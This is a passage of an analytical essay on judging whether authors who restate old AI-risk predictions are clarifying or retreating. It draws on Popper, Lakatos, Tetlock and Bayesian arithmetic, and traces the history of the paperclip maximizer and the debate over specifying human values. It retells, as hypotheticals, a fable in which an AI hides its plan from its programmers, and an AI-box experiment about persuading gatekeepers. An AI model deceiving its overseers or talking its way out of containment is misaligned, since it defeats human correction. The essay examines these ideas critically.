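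At least two people should grade every line separately before they compare results. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of lines given the same grade, but some grades will match by chance. Suppose two raters each mark 40 per cent of lines right, 50 per cent wrong and 10 per cent ambiguous. If they graded at random in those proportions, they would agree 0.4² + 0.5² + 0.1² = 42 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the raters' grades matched on 70 per cent of lines, as those from Spicer's model and Arb did, kappa would be (0.70 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

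Raters can also agree because they share a bias. Luu made this complaint about Armstrong's volunteers, many of whom came from LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded. The worry is greater for Yudkowsky's own predictions, so the raters should include someone who thinks he is usually right and someone who thinks he is usually wrong. If those two give different grades under the same written reading, they disagree about what happened or about how closely a prediction must match events to count as correct, and quoting more of the old text won't settle that.

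## Telling a clarification from a retreat

When an old claim scores badly on its literal reading, the author or a defender often replies that it meant something else. A judge then has to decide whether that reply is a clarification, a revision or a retreat. It helps to ask four questions in order:

1. Was the restated claim in print before the event?
2. Did the author reason or act on it at the time?
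3. Does it forbid anything that the old claim forbade?
4. Did the author announce a change?

An author's earlier writing and conduct show whether the claim has changed at all. If it has, comparing what the old and new versions rule out shows how much the author has given up. The change is a revision if the author announced it and a retreat if not.

### Whether the claim was there before the event

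An author accused of moving the goalposts has a good defence if they wrote down the restated claim before the event, because they couldn't have fitted it to the outcome. Gwern's account of Yudkowsky and neural networks has this support, because the safety objection is in the chapter Yudkowsky drafted in 2006.

A writer can make two claims, and finding one doesn't remove the other. Quoting Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter shows that his safety objection is old, but he also expected little from neural networks, and that expectation still failed. This matters most with prolific authors, who have usually written a cautious sentence somewhere. That sentence probably qualifies a bold claim in the same passage, but probably not one in an essay written three years later, unless the author linked the two.

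If nobody can find the restated claim in the old texts, that counts against the defender, but sometimes only slightly, because authors leave out what they think their readers already assume.

Where the wording of a claim is unclear, what writers did can help show what they meant. The Singularity Institute's denial that more data or computing power would be enough is unclear, but around the same time the institute began developing its own programming language, Flare. People who expected progress to come mainly from data and hardware would hardly have started with a programming language, so the project supports reading the denial as a claim that design mattered most. Similarly, in 2002 Yudkowsky tested his claim about boxed AI by trying to talk gatekeepers into letting him out, which makes sense only if the dispute was about persuasion.

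A writer's conduct is poor evidence of what they predicted if it would make sense on either reading. Someone who buys fire insurance hasn't predicted a fire, and someone who spends a career on AI risk may think disaster is only 10 per cent likely.

### What the restated claim still forbids

For the philosopher Karl Popper, a theory forbids an event if the event would show the theory to be false. Popper (1962), in *Science*, traced the idea to Vienna in 1919, where friends of his admired Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler because their theories seemed to explain everything. Popper once told Adler about a child's case that didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to that experience.

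Popper thought the case had not confirmed Adler's theory, since Adler could have explained any behaviour in the same way. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another dies trying to save the child. Adler could explain both by feelings of inferiority, because the first man might need to prove that he dares to commit a crime and the second that he dares to attempt the rescue. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If astronomers had found no shift, that would have refuted the theory.

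Marxism is the closer parallel to a disputed restatement because, on Popper's account, it began by making testable predictions about the coming revolution. When these failed, Marx's followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree, which made the theory irrefutable. Critics have accused Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a view that no evidence could count against.

In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper listed four ways to rescue a theory from contrary evidence. Its supporters can add a special assumption, change a definition, doubt the observer or doubt the theorist's competence. He allowed people to change a definition if they then re-examined the theory "as if it were new", but he ruled out "surreptitious alterations of usage". Suppose an author predicted superintelligence by 2020 and in 2021 redefined the word so that search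 engines counted. The author may use the word that way, but is then making a new claim about something that already exists, and deserves no credit for foresight.

A judge can apply this to a restatement by listing the events that each version rules out. Omohundro's 2007 claim ruled out a sufficiently advanced AI that made no effort to protect itself or gather resources, unless someone had counteracted those drives. His one-sentence version from 2016 is about what a chess player has reason to do, and it rules out no machine behaviour. If somebody built an AI that the 2007 claim ruled out, a defender who answered with the 2016 sentence would be abandoning the whole original prediction. Omohundro has not faced that situation, and he offered the sentence as a summary, so for now it is a poor summary rather than a retreat.

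The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper was too quick to declare theories refuted, and wanted to judge a series of theories rather than a single one. In the series described in *Science as Successful Prediction* (Lakatos 1970), each theory adds an assumption to the one before, or reinterprets its terms, to deal with an awkward fact. Lakatos called the series progressive if every new version keeps the unrefuted part of the previous one and also predicts something unexpected, and if some of those predictions come true. Otherwise, he called it degenerating. The clearest sign of degeneration is a "content-decreasing" reinterpretation, which removes a contradiction by changing what the words mean and explains nothing further.

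In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) compared predictions from Newton's theory with predictions from Marxism. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, and it did, after both men had died. Marxists had predicted that the working class would become absolutely poorer and that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society. When living standards rose and the revolution came in Russia, they explained both. Lakatos complained that these explanations were "cooked up after the event" and led to no successful predictions.

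Applying Lakatos's approach to old claims about AI means putting all of an author's versions of a claim in date order and checking what each one dropped and added. A single narrowing may be harmless, but five in a row, each soon after a failure and none predicting anything, would look bad even if every step seemed reasonable by itself.

A restatement can be weaker than the original in one respect and stronger in another. In their later version of the AI-box argument, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any channel that makes an AI useful also makes it dangerous. This is weaker than the 2002 version about the gatekeeper, since a dangerous AI might still fail to get out. But it covers more kinds of harm, including harm by an AI that never persuades anyone.

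If no text from around 2010 shows early AI risk writers making the later argument, they have changed their claim and presented the new one as what they meant all along. Even then, they have not dodged a refutation, because no lab has tested the original claim by sealing a transhuman AI in with a gatekeeper. The change would mislead readers about the argument's history, but that is much less harmful than hiding a failed prediction.

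### Announced changes and hidden ones

An announcement of a changed view is useful only if it says what the old claim was. Yudkowsky's July 2000 notice did this by appearing above the old plan and saying which part he had given up. If an author writes only that their thinking has developed, readers can't tell which earlier claims to stop believing.

Announcing a change doesn't make it a good one. The Marxists who explained rising living standards with a theory of imperialism did so openly, but Lakatos still thought their programme was degenerating. He also thought people could honestly stick with a degenerating programme and try to improve it, as long as they kept "the record public". An author can therefore be honest about a change that leaves the claim empty, or silently adopt a claim that is true and important.

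Some authors retreat to a modest claim when criticized, then go back to the bold one when the critics have left. In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (Shackel, 2005), Nicholas Shackel named this pattern after the motte-and-bailey castle, which has a stone tower (the motte) and an area of pleasant land (the bailey). The owner lives on the land, withdraws to the tower during an attack and returns afterwards. In one of Shackel's examples, Michel Foucault made dramatic statements about truth and power but defined "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Under that definition, the dramatic statements become ordinary remarks about institutions. Shackel argued that Foucault still wanted readers to take them as a theory of truth, since otherwise he had no reason to use the word.

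A judge should look at what writers tell friendly audiences after they have answered a critic. If a writer tells critics that advanced AI *could* seek power and tells supporters the next week that it *will*, the writer has not given up the stronger claim. A judge should also check which claim the writer's evidence supports. Evidence that an AI could seek power supports the modest claim, and a writer who presents it as evidence that AI will do so is using support for the weaker claim to defend the stronger one.

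In a later blog post, Shackel objected to calling the motte-and-bailey a fallacy, because a fallacy is a fault in one argument and he had described a fault in a doctrine, which many people can hold together. He concluded that critics may fairly complain about a doctrine even when some adherents state the bold version and others defend the modest one. This seems right for colleagues who publish jointly, and it would be reasonable to ask MIRI's staff which version of a claim they hold. It is much less fair to assemble a doctrine from posts by strangers who happen to use the same forum. Gwern's generous reading of forecasts he never made himself doesn't count as a retreat by Yudkowsky, who made them.

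### How far an ambiguous claim should fall

Often these questions leave a judge unsure what the author meant. An example with invented numbers shows how much that uncertainty matters.

A reader initially thinks an author's theory and a rival theory each have a 50 per cent chance of being true. Then something happens that had an 80 per cent chance under the rival theory. The author's old text can be read as a strong claim, which gave the event a 10 per cent chance, or as a weak one, which gave it a 50 per cent chance.

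By Bayes' theorem, the reader multiplies each theory's starting probability by the probability it gave the event, then divides by the total for both theories. On the strong reading, the author's theory gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the rival gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, so the author's theory falls to 0.05 / 0.45, or 11 per cent. On the weak reading, it gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and falls to 0.25 / 0.65, or 38 per cent. The author's theory becomes less probable on either reading, so proving that the weak reading is correct doesn't show that the event was irrelevant.

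A reader who is 60 per cent confident in the strong reading can take a weighted average of the two probabilities. The event's probability under the theory is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26. Multiplying by the starting probability of 0.5 gives 0.13, and 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.40) is about 25 per cent. With 10 per cent confidence in the strong reading, the same steps give 0.46, then 0.23, then 0.23 / 0.63, or about 37 per cent.

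| Confidence in the strong reading | Probability the theory gave the event | The theory after the event |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 11% |
| 60% | 0.26 | 25% |
| 10% | 0.46 | 37% |
| 0% | 0.50 | 38% |

Now suppose that the reader was 60 per cent confident in the strong reading before the event. Afterwards the reader decides that such a sensible author can't have meant something so wrong, and cuts that confidence to 10 per cent. The reader's confidence in the theory then falls by about 13 percentage points, to 37 per cent, when it should have fallen by about 25, to 25 per cent. The charitable reading has prevented nearly half of the update. The reader may not notice, because a drop to 37 per cent still looks like a concession.

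A defender might object that the event really is some evidence about what the author meant, since an author with an even chance of being right is less likely to have meant something that failed. That is true, but the 25 per cent already allows for it. The strong reading is correct in two of the four possible cases:

- The author meant the strong claim and the author's theory is true: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.03.
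- The author meant the strong claim and the rival is true: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24.
- The author meant the weak claim and the author's theory is true: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10.
- The author meant the weak claim and the rival is true: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16.

These add up to 0.53, of which the strong reading accounts for 0.27, or 51 per cent. So the event justifies lowering confidence in the strong reading from 60 per cent to 51. Lowering it to 10 per cent would count the event twice.

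A letter from before the event in which the author explained the weak meaning, however, would be new evidence about the text. It could justify moving the reader to 10 per cent and the theory to 37 per cent.

### How experts defend failed forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from experts on politics, and he recorded what they said when the forecasts failed. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's 2005 book of that name, lists seven defences:

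- The test of the forecast was logically flawed.
- An unlikely shock from outside intervened.
- It nearly happened.
- The forecast was right but the timing was off.
- Nobody can predict such things.
- It was the right mistake to make, given the stakes.
- It was bad luck.

Several of these defences have come up in disputes about AI and technology. Kurzweil defended his late predictions as right apart from the timing. Someone who says the Singularity Institute missed its dates because the money never came is claiming the test was flawed. The "right mistake" defence especially suits people who warn of disasters, because a false alarm about extinction does much less harm than a missed threat. It can justify having taken precautions, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

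Any of the seven may be true in a particular case. An expert who uses one is also more candid than one who retreats, because pleading bad timing still means admitting to the prediction. Tetlock tested how far they could excuse the worst forecasters by trying scoring rules that gave credit for such things as near misses. He had divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who fit everything into one big theory, and "foxes", who are more self-critical and draw on many ideas. The hedgehogs forecast worse, and by LeCompte's account only implausibly large adjustments for near misses closed the gap.

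Tetlock also compared how far experts changed their minds with how far they should have under Bayes' theorem. Foxes moved about the same share of that distance after a failed forecast (59 per cent) as after a successful one (60 per cent), while hedgehogs moved 19 per cent after a failure and 80 per cent after a success. In the invented example, a reader who is sure of the strong reading should go from 50 per cent to 11. The average hedgehog would stop at about 43 per cent and the average fox at about 27.

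These figures describe groups of people forecasting politics, so they can't show that a particular writer on AI updated too little. Disputing a score isn't a bad sign in itself, since foxes and hedgehogs did it about equally often. One-sidedness is more telling. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that experts commonly claimed near misses for themselves, but almost none made the same allowance for others whose predictions had failed. A judge can therefore ask defenders whether they would accept the same defence from an opponent. For example, someone who excuses Yudkowsky's dates because progress is hard to time should excuse a sceptic's dates for the same reason.

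### Theories that have to change

The obvious objection is that any theory worth having must be restated as people learn more. Writers on AI in 2003 lacked much of today's vocabulary and had never seen anything like ChatGPT. If every restatement brings a charge of goalpost-moving, writers will either repeat claims they no longer believe or stop writing about their old work.

Lakatos thought people should treat young research programmes leniently because they may take decades to produce anything, and even successful ones conflict with some known facts for a long time. Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, but by the count in Lakatos's *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, scientists took 85 years to go from accepting this as an anomaly to accepting it as a refutation. He also observed that critical discussion can change the problem people are working on while they keep using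 the old terms, so the terms change meaning as a by-product. An author can therefore gradually retreat without meaning to mislead anyone, especially since people misremember their own predictions.

Astronomy also has examples of healthy responses to a failed prediction. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where to look, and found Neptune. They proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but it wasn't there. Both proposals were additions made to save Newton's theory, and both were respectable because people could check them.

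A forecast about AI can change in a similar way. Yudkowsky once pictured a small team in a basement building the first AI that could reprogram itself. An author who held that view might now say that building one will take a company with an enormous data centre, so outsiders will be able to detect every such project from its electricity use. The author has dropped the small team but added a claim that a single undetected project would disprove. If the author says only that somebody will build such an AI somewhere, they have dropped the failed part without replacing it.

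Popper and Lakatos preferred bold theories, however, and their standard is too demanding for someone who was simply overconfident. A forecaster who moves from 95 per cent to 60 per cent has made a less bold claim, but it may well be a better one. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, found that people who update their beliefs in small increments are better forecasters, so frequent modest changes are a good sign. But ten small changes can turn "almost certain" into "possible" without any one of them seeming worth announcing, so it helps to keep a dated list.

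A healthy revision can rule out no more than the old claim did, as long as the author says what has changed, accepts the old claim's failure as part of the record, and doesn't credit the new claim with surviving tests that came before it. A retreat meets none of these conditions, because the author says there was only ever one claim.

Proving that an author retreated doesn't refute the new claim. Popper pointed out that a pseudo-science may stumble on the truth. He thought that a resemblance to astrology had led Galileo to reject the correct idea that the moon causes the tides. Shackel called the diagnosis of a motte-and-bailey "invariably fatal". That may be true of a doctrine that survives only by switching between two versions, but people withdraw to the modest version because they can defend it. A critic who shows that an author has moved from "AI will seek power" to "AI could seek power"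 has damaged the author's record, but must still argue about whether AI could seek power. The author has to show that the old advice follows from the weaker claim. Sometimes it will, since even a modest chance of a very bad outcome can justify expensive precautions.

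## The paperclip maximizer and its two meanings

In the best-known version of the paperclip story, somebody asks an AI for paperclips and it turns the world into them. Yudkowsky says this is a distortion and that nobody in the original story asked for paperclips. If he is right, some apparent evidence against the popular version has little bearing on the original. For example, a current chatbot asked to help with a paperclip business will not propose dismantling the planet.

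### The texts of 2003

The earliest known mention of a paperclip-making AI is in a message that Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. He wrote that he would be less disturbed by a class of hostile AIs if he expected them to have any of the qualities under discussion except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that such a goal seems "stupid" to people only because of their "full moral architectures". He brought up paperclips without introduction and didn't explain how an AI would come to have that goal.

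Bostrom presented his paper that summer at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August, and archived copies of his homepage show that he put it online between 29 July and 5 August. Authors usually submit conference papers months ahead, so he may have written his before March, and the dates don't establish who thought of paperclips first. Bostrom cited Yudkowsky on two other subjects but credited nobody with the example. When the podcaster Sam Harris asked about its origin, Yudkowsky answered "As far as I know, it's me", but said it could still be Bostrom, according to MIRI's transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018).

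Bostrom used the example twice, first to argue that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence's sole goal might be to serve humanity, he wrote, or it might be "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and the superintelligence would resist any attempt to change that goal. Three sections later he returned to the example and explained how such a goal could arise if well-meaning programmers make "a big mistake in designing its goal system".

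Even in that example, nobody wants paperclips. The programmers could have been aiming at any goal, perhaps friendliness, which Bostrom had just recommended as the top goal. His next example is closer to the popular moral. A superintelligence might bring about a world that people now think they want but that lacks something essential, and he warned that we need to be careful what we wish for "because we might get it".

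### The factory and the squiggles

Most retellings now include a request for paperclips, and often a factory. In a typical version, from the article *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, somebody programs a machine to get as many paper clips as possible. It collects them, makes itself smarter so that it can collect more, and then buys them, steals them and perhaps turns the whole earth into a paper-clip factory. Bostrom also told the story this way in a later interview, describing an AI that runs a paperclip factory and an owner who is delighted as it gets smarter and more productive. He called this a cartoon that stands for a wider class of failures.

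The factory version is a failure of outer alignment, like the story of the enchanted broom. The AI pursues exactly the objective it received, but that objective leaves out nearly everything else the owner wanted.

Yudkowsky told Harris that this version gets two things wrong. He said that the first general AI will come from a laboratory that is trying to build one, just as the first airplane did not assemble itself in a junk heap, and that the people there will not be foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips. He worried that it is technically hard to give an AI any particular goal and have it keep that goal, so the AI ends up with what he called a "randomly rolled utility function". That function's maximum might happen to be a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip. He used "paperclips" to stand for anything that would be worthless even to someone with very broad ideas about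 what is valuable.

The shapes are tiny because smaller ones take less material. If the AI's goal gives one point for every object of a certain shape, whatever its size, the AI scores more by making smaller objects. An ordinary paperclip weighs about a gram, and a gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. If the shape needs only 10,000 atoms, the AI can make 5 × 10¹⁸ objects from one gram of carbon, so it would have no reason to make steel paperclips. Yudkowsky doesn't insist that the shapes would be tiny, however. In a later online discussion he guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles, and admitted that he had never considered the question before that day.

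By October 2022 he was explaining the example on Twitter in terms of inner alignment. On this account, the builders aim at something useful, but training produces a system that pursues something else. Better instructions, such as a request for a thousand paperclips and no harm to anyone, could save the factory owner, but they wouldn't help builders whose system has not adopted the goal they gave it.

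### How the wiki entry changed

The *Paperclip maximizer* entry on LessWrong's first wiki credited the example to Bostrom. Its editors explained that paperclips were a good choice because nobody was likely to build such a machine and the goal carried no emotional charge, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The example was meant to show that a highly intelligent agent could have goals "completely alien to ours" and destroy people as a side effect. The editors wrote nothing about a system that acquires a different goal from the one its builders intended. The entry still had the same definition and credit on 23 September 2020, according to the copy titled *Paperclip Maximizer* on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong.

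Some time between then and April 2023, Raymond Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, renamed the entry "Squiggle Maximizer". The edit history of *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* shows that he also added a historical note. He first wrote in it, as fact, that the "originally intended lesson was of inner alignment failure", and in his next edit he attributed this claim with the words "Yudkowsky has since stated". He also changed the credit twice, first from Bostrom to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom "circa 2003", and then to Yudkowsky alone on the Extropians list.

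The softened note is much better than the original because readers can now see that the account came later and who gave it. The new credit is less careful, since Yudkowsky himself had left open the possibility that Bostrom was first, and the Extropians message mentions paperclips but not squiggles.

Several readers objected on the entry's discussion page. One wrote that the two maximizers are different ideas, and that a shared origin is "just etymology" and doesn't decide what a phrase means now. Another thought the paperclip story was still good for teaching newcomers, and asked where anyone had argued that molecular squiggles were a likelier outcome than paperclips or anything else. A third asked whether all superintelligences with an inner alignment failure would be squiggle maximizers, or only some. In a separate discussion, someone complained that the renaming had also relabelled old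 posts.

The complaint about relabelling is a good one. Posts from 2010 and 2011 with "paperclip maximizers" in their titles now appear under a heading their authors had never seen, and a newcomer could easily conclude that the posts were about squiggles. The renaming was also incomplete. The retitled entry still describes an AI that vaporizes all humans to eliminate cancer and another that turns all available matter into computer processors to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Both pursue the goal they were built with, as the factory AI does.

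LessWrong now also has a separate page on the older idea, *Paperclip maximizer*, which Yudkowsky and others last updated in October 2025. It defines the maximizer by its utility function, which is the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. The page does not explain how the AI got that function.

Meanwhile, the correction has spread, and people repeat it as established fact. A later LessWrong post, *the flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, names Yudkowsky as the original creator and calls the common version "bastardized".

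### Did Yudkowsky use the example this way before 2018?

The 2003 wording doesn't settle the matter, because Yudkowsky didn't explain where the goal came from. He came closest in the same email thread, where he gave AIXI-tl as an example of a system that would be superhumanly effective and hostile without being conscious. AIXI-tl is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that takes whatever actions it expects to earn the most reward. Someone might hope to make such an agent kind by rewarding kindness, and find that it pursued only the reward. That resembles Yudkowsky's later account, since the builder aims at one thing and gets another. But AIXI-tl seeks reward because Hutter defined it that way, so its behaviour matches its objective.

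People on these lists kept using the example in the following years without explaining why the AI had that goal. In February 2004 a participant on SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had founded, asked why anything else would matter to "a mind that only wants paperclips". The same message, *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, includes the advice that anyone who wants something besides paperclips should not build "a paperclip optimization process". This advice hardly suggests that the builder was trying to make something else. In Yudkowsky's 2008 post "The True Prisoner's Dilemma", the maximizer comes from another dimension, so no human programmed it.

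In March 2016 Yudkowsky summarized his views for the economist Bryan Caplan in an exchange published by Econlib (2016). He used the paperclip maximizer to illustrate instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to similar intermediate steps, such as gathering resources. He wrote that the maximizer doesn't hate people, but that they are made of atoms it can use for paperclips.

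Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an undated entry on a website that Yudkowsky helped create in the mid-2010s, comes closer to the later account. A linked page defines a "paperclip" as any arrangement of matter that would be worthless even from a very cosmopolitan perspective, which is almost exactly how he later defined it for Harris. A commenter added that people who predict a paperclip maximizer "if X goes wrong" expect an AI that pursues a goal, not necessarily paperclips, that isn't very close to what humans prefer, and that leaves the world just as worthless as a result. The builders in this case evidently aimed for something better and missed. But the comment is undated, and they could have missed because they specified the goal badly.

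Yudkowsky had something like the squiggle idea long before 2018. In the chapter he drafted in 2006, he retold a story, possibly a legend, about a neural network that learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones when its makers thought they were teaching it to spot camouflaged tanks. He then imagined a superintelligence that learned about human happiness from pictures of smiling faces and covered the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. So crediting him with the idea is not reading a later doctrine into an earlier text, the error Skinner warned against. But he illustrated the idea with smiles, which leaves open what he meant by the paperclips.

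The timing also supports the restatement, because Yudkowsky gave it to Harris in February 2018, five years before GPT-4, so he was not reacting to chatbots that understand requests. But he had seen neural networks succeed at other things. In the same conversation, he said that ten years earlier he would have focused much more on AI that rewrites itself, and that the game-playing program AlphaZero had made it more plausible that an AI could become dangerous without rewriting itself. His view of how people would build AI had changed, which may have affected how he remembered his old example.

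### A lesson about intelligence and goals

The example may at first have illustrated only that a very intelligent machine can have a pointless goal, not the factory problem or the squiggle problem. Bostrom (2012) called this the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

Yudkowsky made this point in 2003 when he remarked that paperclips seem stupid only to creatures with human morals, and Bostrom's first passage makes it as well. Yudkowsky's memory of the original conversation fits it too. He told Harris that somebody had argued that people shouldn't stand in the way of minds smarter than themselves, because whatever those minds created would be worthwhile. To answer that, he needed only to describe a superintelligence that creates something worthless, and how it came to want paperclips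 didn't matter to the argument. In another account of the "original usage and intended meaning", he again described the danger of handing the future to "just any superintelligence", and mentioned neither training nor inner alignment.

Later in the interview with Harris, Yudkowsky used paperclips to defend the orthogonality thesis. If a powerful being offered humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip, people would become very good at making paperclips. They would also keep growing food, doing science and defending themselves, because all of that would help them make more. He claimed that an AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be just as competent. The argument holds whether the AI got its goal from a foolish owner, a programmer's mistake or a training process that went wrong.

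This reading explains the early texts better than the other two, but that doesn't mean people added both of the other lessons later. Bostrom's paper already described a mistake by the programmers. Neither text from 2003 includes the owner who asks for paperclips or the training process that produces a goal nobody chose.

### How much of the restatement holds up

Yudkowsky is almost certainly right that the example did not begin with a factory owner's request. He is very probably right that paperclips stood for any worthless thing, since Bostrom also called the goal arbitrary. He remembers the example as involving molecular shapes and a goal that its makers had lost control of. That is plausible, particularly given the smiley faces, but nobody has produced a text dated before 2018 that connects this idea to paperclips. The weakest claim is that the original lesson was specifically about inner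 alignment, because a "randomly rolled" goal could equally come from a training process, bad code or no plan at all.

By the tests for a retreat, most of the restatement is a clarification. The part about inner alignment goes beyond the surviving texts. It would be a retreat if Yudkowsky had originally used paperclips to teach the factory lesson, but nothing he wrote in 2003 suggests that he did.

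An earlier message could change this. Yudkowsky remembered writing one in which he first described an AI whose makers lose control of its utility function and whose goal is best satisfied by tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. Nobody seems to have claimed the money, but that is only weak evidence against his recollection, because searches of the old archives are unreliable. When one person had Claude search both mailing lists, it reported no paperclips on SL4 before June 2004, missing the message from February 2004.

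If the message turns up and describes a goal picked at random, it would confirm what he told Harris but wouldn't affect the inner alignment claim. If it describes programmers who trained an AI to do something useful and got paperclips instead, the wiki's historical note would be right. Any message from those years in which he described someone telling the AI to make paperclips would be strong evidence against him.

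His argument with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard is a promising place to look. Hibbard wanted machines to learn to value human happiness from people's faces and voices, and Yudkowsky answered that proposal in 2006 with the smiley-face example. The two were already arguing on SL4 and another list by 10 May 2003, when Yudkowsky posted *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He had first mentioned paperclips on the Extropians list two months earlier.

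## Whether AI was expected to misunderstand human values

The dispute over GPT-4 that Matthew Barnett described in 2023 is harder to judge than the one over paperclips, because the two sides often have different claims in mind. One claim is about whether an AI can understand what people want. Another is about whether people can specify what they want in a form that a machine can use as a goal, such as a function that scores outcomes. A third is about whether the AI will care about that goal and pursue it instead of some other one. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. A con man understands what his victims want without caring about it, and an employee can ignore a company's exact written instructions.

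Each side thought the other had missed the point because Barnett's criticism is mostly about specifying human values, while MIRI's replies were mostly about whether an AI would understand and care about them.

### What the four texts claimed

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which uses a small time machine to keep resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. Its owner wants to save his mother from a burning building. The pump doesn't understand English, so he identifies her with a photograph and tells it to favour outcomes in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

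The Outcome Pump in Yudkowsky's story understands nothing and reliably delivers whatever its function rewards, so only the function can be wrong. On a literal reading, then, the story is about the difficulty of specifying what you want. But Yudkowsky also wrote about what a genie values. He said that the only safe genie is one that shares all its owner's standards, and that nobody would need to word a wish carefully for a genie like that.

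Rob Bensinger's essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (2013) was partly a reply to Richard Loosemore, who had argued that a machine that couldn't tell "maximize human pleasure" from an order to put everyone on a dopamine drip would be too stupid to threaten anybody. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would know what its makers meant, but denied that it would therefore want the same thing. He argued that its goals would come from the "seed", the much simpler program that people wrote at the start. The programmers couldn't ask the superintelligence how to write the seed, because it wouldn't exist yet. Bensinger also thought the seed might be too simple to understand an instruction such as "Be Friendly", and that getting a machine to understand it fully seemed at least as hard as programming friendliness directly.

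In *The AI Alignment Problem*, the abstract of a talk at Stanford, Yudkowsky (2016) asked whether someone who could "formally specify the preferences" of an arbitrarily powerful agent could get it to move one strawberry onto a plate safely. For this question, he assumed that the agent would have whatever preferences people specified, and that the difficulty was in specifying them.

He also told the audience a fable, recorded in MIRI's transcript, *AI Alignment*. Programmers build an AI to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can do this only by making people happy. As it gets smarter, it proposes injecting people with heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. It then thinks of altering people's brains so they produce their own opiates. By now it knows the programmers would object, so it hides the plan, and it impresses them by getting new moral problems right. This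 AI understands people well enough to deceive them, and it goes wrong because the programmers gave it a bad goal.

Soares's 2017 talk covers all three claims. MIRI's transcript, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, lists some of what Mickey left out of the broom's objective, such as penalties of 10 points for a flooded workshop and 1,000,000 for a death. In a footnote, Soares considers the suggestion that a smart enough AI could simply follow instructions in ordinary language. He expected such an AI might learn a lot about human language and concepts, but saw no reason for that knowledge to "leak out" and change its objective. He also wrote that nobody would know how to put "Do What I Mean" into code.

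Soares thought people might instead get a system to learn the concept of value from data. He worried that the system could learn a goal that matched people's goal in training but diverged from it elsewhere. Evolution had already produced such a mismatch when it selected human brains only for passing on genes. People came to value love and good food for their own sake, and they use contraception.

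### Barnett's argument

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* now opens with a disclaimer that Barnett is not saying MIRI thought AIs wouldn't understand human values. This is the misreading he most wants to prevent. He also does not argue that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that anyone has completely solved the problem of specifying them.

His argument starts from the value identification problem, which he distinguishes from the problem of building an AI that understands values. An AI might know which outcomes are good and still lie about them or say nothing. A solution to value identification would be a function that people could use to evaluate any outcome. In principle, they could then give it to a machine built to maximise any function it receives.

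Barnett then argues that MIRI expected such a function to be hard to get. MIRI's writers had called the complexity of human values a central difficulty, and Yudkowsky had told the fable about smiles when explaining why alignment is hard. In a 2016 paper, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

Barnett said GPT-4 was well on the way to supplying a "human value function". In his view, it could judge whether an outcome was good or bad about as sensibly as an ordinary person, and it generally did what users meant rather than what they literally said. He expected that people would soon be able to ask models that handle more than text for such judgments, and to use the answers as an adequate version of the function. He thought part of the problem was turning out to be easier than MIRI had said, and that its researchers should probably become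 more optimistic.

Barnett argues that Yudkowsky did not require an AI to have better moral judgement than an ordinary person, in reply to a possible objection that an AI with great power would need it. In the 2007 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that what had to be captured was "all the judgments you would make", and he argued that these are complex but finite because a brain contains them. Barnett also quotes a later essay in which Yudkowsky says that by alignment he means an AI that does not kill literally everyone, a much more modest goal than perfect values.

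Barnett concludes that the complexity of human values implies only that an AI must learn them, because nobody can write them out by hand. He thinks this rules out some very naive plans but is little evidence about whether alignment is hard for systems that learn from data.

### Yudkowsky's and Bensinger's replies

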